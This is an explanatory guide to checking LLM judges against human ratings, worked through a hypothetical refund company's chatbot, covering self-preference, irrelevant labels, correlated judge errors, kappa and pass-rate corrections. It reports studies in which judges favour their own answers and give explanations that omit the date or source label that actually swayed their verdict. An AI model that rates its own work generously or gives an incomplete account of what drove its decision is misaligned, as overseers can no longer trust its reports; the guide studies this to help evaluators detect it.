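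Llama 3.1 8B's apparent self-preference on a set of reading-comprehension questions was not real. It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better answer, compared with about 41% for other models' wrong answers. Gemma 2 9B did favor its own answers on general chatbot requests. It gave its own worse answers a probability of 43.5%, almost 23 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Overall, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

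Two 2026 studies of rubric scoring with newer models reach different conclusions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that, after controlling for quality, there was no significant self-preference across ten judges on any part of its rubric, though the judges varied widely. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own work and other models' work, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work highly.

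*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers. Each judge ranked its own answers 0.32 to 2.94 places higher than outside judges did. Two GPT models had the largest gaps, although their answers ranked only second and fourth in overall performance.

Ranks remove the effect of a judge being generous or strict, but the outside judges are also models and may have blind spots. A judge that favors thoroughness will write thorough answers and then rank them highly, as Liu and colleagues' second explanation predicts. Whether this harms an evaluation depends on whether the people who read the answers also prefer thorough ones.

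The refund company can measure self-preference by having both people and the judge score replies from two models, one of which is the judge itself. Suppose people give both models' replies an average of 3.6 for tone, while the judge gives its own replies 4.1 and the other model's 3.8. The judge scores its own replies 0.5 higher than people do and the other model's 0.2 higher, so the estimated self-preference is the difference, 0.3. The company needs enough human ratings to distinguish that difference from noise.

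The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different developer than the models under test. Some bias may remain, because judges also favoured models that behaved like them in research cited by *Who Judges Matters* (2026). Changing the judge matters less if the company is comparing two prompts for the same model, since any preference for that model's style helps both prompts about equally.

### Labels that change the verdict

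Prompts often include details about an answer that are irrelevant to its quality. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested how such details affect pairwise verdicts. They attached made-up labels to two answers, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. The labels described the answer's source and date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The judge gave a short reason for each choice, so the researchers could also check whether the judge mentioned the label.

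In one test, one answer in each pair was labeled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025. The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose an answer when it was labeled 2025, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the date. Each figure comes from 100 pairs.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: date mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: date mentioned |
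|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date. Judges also favoured answers labelled as expert work over those labelled as human, and human over AI, but almost never gave the source as a reason.

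Some of these shifts are defensible. A reader who knows nothing else about two scientific explanations has good reason to trust the more recent one. The same preference is harder to defend for stories, and so is a judge's explanation that omits something that changed its verdict. All six judges are older models, so current models need to be tested separately.

The refund company may have labels of this kind in its data, such as "drafted by new model" or "approved by senior agent". It can test a pairwise judge by swapping the labels between replies, and a pointwise judge by scoring the same reply with each label in turn. The remedy is to delete every label that the judge doesn't need to apply the criterion. Today's date, for example, has to stay if the judge is checking when the refund will arrive. Deleting labels can't hide clues within the reply itself, such as a formal style that suggests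 an educated writer.

### What an explanation can show

An explanation that discusses only clarity and accuracy is therefore weak evidence that nothing else affected the verdict. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tested explanations in pointwise scoring more directly. The judges listed the errors in a text, rated the severity of each and then gave an overall score. The researchers edited the list and had the judge produce a new score from the edited list. If the score depended on the listed errors, it should have changed.

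The three judges, all open models from 2024, often gave the same score after the errors listed for a text were edited. One edit added an error that covered the whole text, with maximum severity and a comment that it completely compromised the text's quality. For stories, each judge's score stayed the same in more than half of cases. For summaries, it stayed the same in 29% to 76% of cases, depending on the judge and the collection. Rewriting the comments to sound more or less serious often affected the score more than changing the severity numbers.

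The explanation can still be useful as a list of things to check. If the judge writes that a reply ignores the customer's earlier messages, a support manager can check whether it does. But fixing this fault won't necessarily raise the score. To find out whether it does, the manager has to change the reply and have the judge score it again.

Alternatively, a program can calculate the total from the individual verdicts, as HealthBench does. The total then depends only on the listed items, although the judge's reasons for each verdict remain uncertain. Terentowicz and colleagues note that one metric that adds up error penalties this way correlates less well with human ratings.

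### Why several judges can share a mistake

Averaging the verdicts of a panel of judges can offset biases that point in different directions, such as when one judge favours the first answer and another favours the second. Using judges from different developers also limits self-preference, because each model favours at most its own family's replies.

A majority vote among model judges doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share. Suppose three judges each give a wrong verdict on 20% of replies. If their mistakes are independent, at least two judges are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, of replies. If they are all wrong on the same replies, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the company pays for two extra judges without gaining any accuracy.

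Current judges seem to be closer to the second case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used nine collections of human judgments to compare GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text. On all seven collections that used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For the ratings of assistant replies in one collection, the average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

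They then selected the 84 wrong verdicts on these scales in which Jev was most confident. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated Jev's wrong answer in 95% of verdicts. No panel that took the median verdict was clearly more accurate than its best single member.

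Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable opinions. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on those where the raters disagreed. But the judges also repeated errors on items where the human raters were unanimous. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest possible causes, including similar training data, a reluctance to give top scores, and rating conventions that the human raters knew but the rubric left out. A company can fix only the last of these itself, by writing its conventions into the rubric.

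Before paying for a panel, the refund company can test whether its judges make the same mistakes. It needs replies that people have already labelled, so that it can measure how often a second judge is wrong on the replies the first judge got wrong. If the second judge is wrong on 20% of all replies but on 70% of these, it will correct few of the first judge's mistakes. The company would then probably gain more from having a support manager read some of the replies on which both judges agree.

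## Checking a judge against human ratings

A judge can pass every bias test and still score replies differently from the people it replaces. To check, the refund company needs people to rate some of the same replies.

### Collecting the ratings

The company should first draw a random sample of the replies its chatbot has sent. Replies that staff invent tend to be clearly good or clearly bad, which makes any judge seem more accurate than it is. Rare but serious cases, such as a reply that reveals another customer's details, should be sampled and reported separately, because 200 random replies might not contain one.

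Several people then rate each reply independently, using the judge's criterion and the same conversation. They don't see the judge's scores, which could sway them. To build RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues tried out professional annotation teams on a pilot set, hired the most accurate, trained them further and rewrote the guideline where it had caused errors. The hired annotators and an internal group then labelled every case separately. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of cases, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The annotation took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case. Customer replies are much shorter and should take less time.

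Before looking at the judge, the company measures how well the raters agree with one another. For scores on a scale, it can use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs rather than between raters. In the study of teacher interviews by Han and colleagues, three trained evaluators rated each of 60 interpretations. The intraclass correlation was only 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater, but 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three. A standard formula connects these figures. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

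*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.5, the average rating has a reliability of 0.75 with three raters and 0.83 with five. The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach with the average rating. With three raters, this limit is about 0.87, because the remaining variation is noise that no judge could predict.

Poor agreement often points to a gap in the criterion. The company should close it and collect new ratings before it blames the judge.

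The company then splits the rated replies into two parts. It uses the first part to revise the judge's prompt, reading the replies where the judge and the raters disagree, and tests the finished prompt once on the second. Without the split, luck would inflate the measured agreement. Suppose the company tries ten prompts on 100 replies, and each prompt would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the best of the ten would show about 86% agreement if their errors were independent.

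A new judge model needs its own check against human ratings. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that existing guidance for practitioners recommends running a changed judge on the same human-rated set. This requires only new model calls, because the ratings remain usable as long as the criterion and the kind of message stay the same.

### Why raw agreement misleads

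Suppose people call 90 of 100 replies good and 10 bad. Judge A passes everything. Judge B makes some mistakes in both directions.

| | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Judge B | 86 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 92% | 0.56 |

Judge A is useless, yet its agreement with people is only two points lower than Judge B's. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

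κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. For Judge A, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so κ is 0. For Judge B, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56.

The two groups of RuVerBench annotators also agreed about 90% of the time, but their kappa was 0.81. That implies they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, so their 90% is far better evidence of agreement beyond chance than Judge A's.

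Rao and Callison-Burch report a real case of this problem. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies, giving every reply the same rating matched the human label 60% of the time, while their three main LLM judges matched it only 39% to 55% of the time. Yet the constant rating has a kappa of 0 and can't separate good replies from bad ones. The judges' scores did follow the human labels to some extent.

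Kappa also depends on the share of replies that are good, so kappas from different samples are hard to compare. A judge that passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.65 if half the replies are good, but only 0.20 if 99% are. The company should therefore report both pass rates. Fiedler summarises them with Youden's J, the pass rate for good replies minus the pass rate for bad ones, which is 0.65 for this judge whatever share of the replies is good.

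### Ranking well and scoring badly

If a judge scores every reply one point lower than human raters do, it still ranks the replies in the same order, and adding one point to each score corrects the error. Errors are harder to correct when the judge scores some replies too high and others too low, and a correlation coefficient doesn't show how large those errors are.

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared human ratings with scores from models that judge answers to questions about images. They used 5,717 answers in 14 categories, and each answer had a rating from 1 to 5 from one person. They used half the ratings to learn how much a judge's scores tended to differ from the human ones. For each answer in the other half, they calculated an interval meant to contain the human score 90% of the time.

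On questions about charts, the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B had a correlation of 0.51 with the human scores, its highest in any category. But its intervals for those questions averaged 3.1 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. An interval that wide, such as 1.9 to 5, rules out few scores. In another category the correlation was only 0.16, yet the intervals were narrower, at 2.4 points. Even 0.51 is only a moderate correlation, so "can rank" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result.

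All three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested gave scores closer to the middle of the scale than people did. They scored answers that people rated 1 too high by 0.9 to 2.0 points, and answers that people rated 5 too low by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Noise in the human ratings would produce some of this pattern, because a single person's rating of 1 often comes from an unusually harsh rater.

The same judge did far better on a collection of image captions with ratings averaged over several people. Its correlation rose to 0.91 and its intervals shrank to 0.7 points. The captions were also a simpler, better-defined task, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the task and how much from the cleaner ratings.

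The similar result from Han and colleagues is based on much less data. Their judge's ranking of five models had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which could easily arise by chance with so few models (*p* = 0.28). Both rankings did place the same two models last. The judge's average scores differed from the human averages by 0.91 points on a five-point scale.

Alongside the correlation, the refund company should therefore report the average size of its judge's errors and whether the scores are mostly too high or too low.

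### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 unrated replies. On the rated sample, it passes 95% of the replies that people call good and 30% of those they call bad. If θ is the true share of good replies, the judge's pass rate should be:

0.80 = 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests.

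Without it, the judge also understates improvement. If only 40% of an earlier chatbot's replies were good, the judge would have passed 56% of them. The true share of good replies would have risen by 37 points, from 40% to 77%, but the judge's pass rate would have risen by only 24. The difference in pass rates is always the true difference multiplied by J, which is 0.65 here.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the 95% and the 30% are themselves estimates from a limited number of rated replies. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) points out that people who use a judge without human scores account for chance in the choice of outputs but ignore their uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues include both. Let *p* be the judge's pass rate on *n* unrated replies, *q*₁ the share of good replies it passes, and *q*₀ the share of bad replies it fails. With *m*₁ good and *m*₀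 bad replies in the rated sample, the standard error of θ is approximately:

(1/J) × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ )

With 100 replies that people rated good and 100 they rated bad, the standard error is 3.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 84%. Ignoring the judge's errors would have given 80%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Having the judge score an unlimited number of replies would reduce the margin only from 7 points to 6, because the human-rated sample would stay the same size.

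Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 rated outputs make the interval narrower than 0.1. That example is a poor guide for this company because its interval is narrower partly due to a corrected pass rate of zero, which means the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

If the company ignored the judge and had people rate 200 random replies, the margin would be about 5.8 points, slightly better than the corrected estimate's. The comparison is even less favourable to the judge because finding 100 bad replies by random sampling would take over 400 ratings. Lee and colleagues show that a judge equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat using the same number of human ratings directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between two models' answers, was good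 enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another collection that was easier to judge.

The judge can still save work later, since the company can apply the same error rates to next month's replies without new ratings. Subtracting the gap between the judge's and the humans' pass rates on the rated sample would be simpler but can mislead, because that gap changes with the share of good replies. If half the rated replies were good, the judge would pass 62.5% of them, 12.5 points too many. Subtracting 12.5 points from this month's 80% would give 67.5%, well below the true 77%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the formula based on error rates, although it assumes that the judge's error rates for good replies and for bad replies don't change between months.

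### Comparing two chatbots with one set of error rates

That assumption often fails when the replies come from different systems. Suppose 70% of the old chatbot's replies are good and 75% of the new one's are. The judge passes 30% of bad replies from either chatbot, but it passes 95% of the old chatbot's good replies and only 85% of the new one's, which are terser. It therefore passes 75.5% of the old chatbot's replies and 71.25% of the new one's. Correcting both with the old chatbot's error rates gives 70% and 63.5%. The correction divides the 4.25-point gap between the pass rates by 0.65, so the better chatbot now looks about 6.5 points worse.

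Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, using exam questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. One comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the better model lower, with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had much steadier J values of 0.64 and 0.67.

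Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference, with intervals for the estimates and the difference. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the systems can't share one set of error rates. If it includes zero, sharing may still be wrong, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference. When J is low for every system, Fiedler advises treating all the estimates with caution rather than switching to another formula.

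### What a majority label hides

All of these calculations assume that each reply is either good or bad. Suppose five people judge the tone of two replies. All five pass the first, but only three pass the second, which opens with the date. Both count as good under a majority vote, so a judge that fails the second loses as much credit as one that fails the first.

Keeping the vote count helps, but it can still mislead. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a rater must choose one answer but could reasonably give more than one. The two people out of five who failed the second reply may have thought it clearly unsuitable. Or they may have thought either verdict reasonable and chosen "fail" to be safe, in which case all five would accept the reply. The votes are the same either way, but raters can show the difference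 by marking all the verdicts they consider reasonable, a selection Guerdan and colleagues call a response set.

Forced choices can also favour the wrong judge. If people and a judge would both accept either "pass" or "fail" for a reply, but people choose "fail" when forced to pick one and the judge chooses "pass", they seem to disagree. A worse judge that also tends to choose "fail" in such cases could score higher. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by the usual agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. When Guerdan and colleagues rated the fluency of SummEval summaries, choosing the judge by a standard agreement measure added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

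The size of the effect on real raters is less certain because the existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated various ways in which people might have resolved their doubts. Their first piece of advice, which doesn't depend on the simulation, is that the instructions should tell raters what to do when torn between answers, or offer a clearly defined "maybe". Where forced choices already exist, they found that collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

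Uncertain human labels can also make a judge look as good as a person, according to a 2025 study by Elangovan and colleagues that Rao and Callison-Burch cite. For example, suppose people always agree on clear replies and choose at random between two labels on the rest, while the judge is right on 90% of the clear ones. If every reply is clear, two people agree 100% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 90% of the time. If only one reply in ten is clear, the figures are 55% and 54%, so the gap almost disappears even though the judge is no better.

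Something similar may have happened with LFQA, a collection of answers to questions from the forum Explain Like I'm Five. Individual raters matched the other raters' label 55% of the time, while the LLM judges reached 65% to 72%. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer reached 68%, and no judge differed significantly from it. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore report results separately for items on which all raters agreed and items on which they split. The refund company can do the same with its own ratings.

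### One standard or a spread of opinion

Some evaluators would rather have the judge predict how opinion divides. If 40% of customers would find a reply cold, a company loses that information when it records only a pass. With a predicted share, the company can also set its own limit, for example by holding back any reply that more than a quarter of customers would dislike. Rao and Callison-Burch describe LLM-Rubric, which models individual raters by converting a judge's answer probabilities into predictions of each person's labels.

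But measuring the spread of opinion takes many raters. With five people per reply, an estimate of a true 60% share has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the company can estimate the spread over hundreds of replies but not for a single reply. The support managers' opinions may also differ from customers'.

The first argument for a single standard is that some disagreements are the company's to settle. For example, if company policy doesn't require replies to apologise, a rater who marks down replies without an apology isn't following the criterion. A settled label also makes the ratings reproducible, and Lee and colleagues' correction requires one. For the same reason, Peng and colleagues removed subjective items and items that no fixed reference could settle, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information without a date. About 6% of the original items were ambiguous or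 impossible to verify.

A single standard is therefore better for rules the company can write down, while customers' reactions are better recorded as a spread, because the company can't decide them on customers' behalf. The refund company could require every reply to acknowledge earlier messages, and separately ask a group of customers whether the wording seems cold and count how many say yes.

### Which qualities and which raters

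A judge that agrees with human raters on one quality may not agree with them on another. Rao and Callison-Burch report that on JUDGE-BENCH, a benchmark by Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), the reliability of LLM judges varied with the property being judged and the human raters' expertise. A company that validates its tone judge against crowd workers therefore can't assume that experienced support managers would agree with the judge.

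In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, agreement between automatic judges and human raters varies with the material being rated. The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa between four automatic judges (three LLMs and the classifier Jev) and the human label, and between one human rater and the others.

| Material | Judges and human label | One rater and the others |
|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.18 | 0.50 |
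| Single turns of a dialogue | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Answers to forum questions | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Topical-Chat replies | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| PersonaChat replies | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges did about as well as a single rater on dialogue but far worse on essays. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed unwritten conventions. These could explain part of the difference, since all four judges gave lower scores than people on six of the seven graded collections. Rounding probably adds to the gap on essays, because almost half the essay labels fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

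Reading the cases where a judge and human raters disagree most can show what the judge gets wrong. In one of Han and colleagues' interviews, the interviewer says, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot." A model interpreted this as astonishment. People gave the interpretation 4.9 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't stated any astonishment. In another excerpt, someone says little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and the model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this interpretation 5, while people gave it 2.2.

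A tone judge with the same habit could mark down a reply for recognising that a customer is annoyed when the customer never used the word. The company could try to correct this by stating in the prompt that the reply may respond to feelings the messages imply, then check the change on the second part of its rated sample.

### Repeating the same judgment

A judge may also give the same text different scores on different runs. *Rating Roulette* reports that LLM judges' scores have low reliability between runs and are almost arbitrary in the worst case. To measure this, the company can switch off any feature that returns stored answers, then score the same 100 replies five times with an identical prompt. If its software drafts new evaluation steps for each run, the test should also draft new steps each time.

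For pass-or-fail verdicts, the simplest measure is the share of replies that get the same verdict all five times. For scores, the company can calculate the intraclass correlation, treating runs as raters. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 across the replies' average scores and 0.3 across repeated scores for the same reply. The reliability of a single run is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, and the formula for several raters gives 0.89 for the average of three runs.

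This baseline also helps when the judge model changes. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their requests for a random 10% of items to see how much the results varied between identical requests. If a new model changes 6% of the company's verdicts but rerunning the old one changes 5%, the switch made little difference. If the new model changes 20%, the company should read the replies whose verdicts changed and compare both models with the human ratings.

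A high share of unchanged scores across runs can be a bad sign, because a metric that gives nearly every text the same score could repeat those scores on every run without distinguishing between the texts. One metric in Han and colleagues' study gave 59 of 60 interpretations the top score for coherence.
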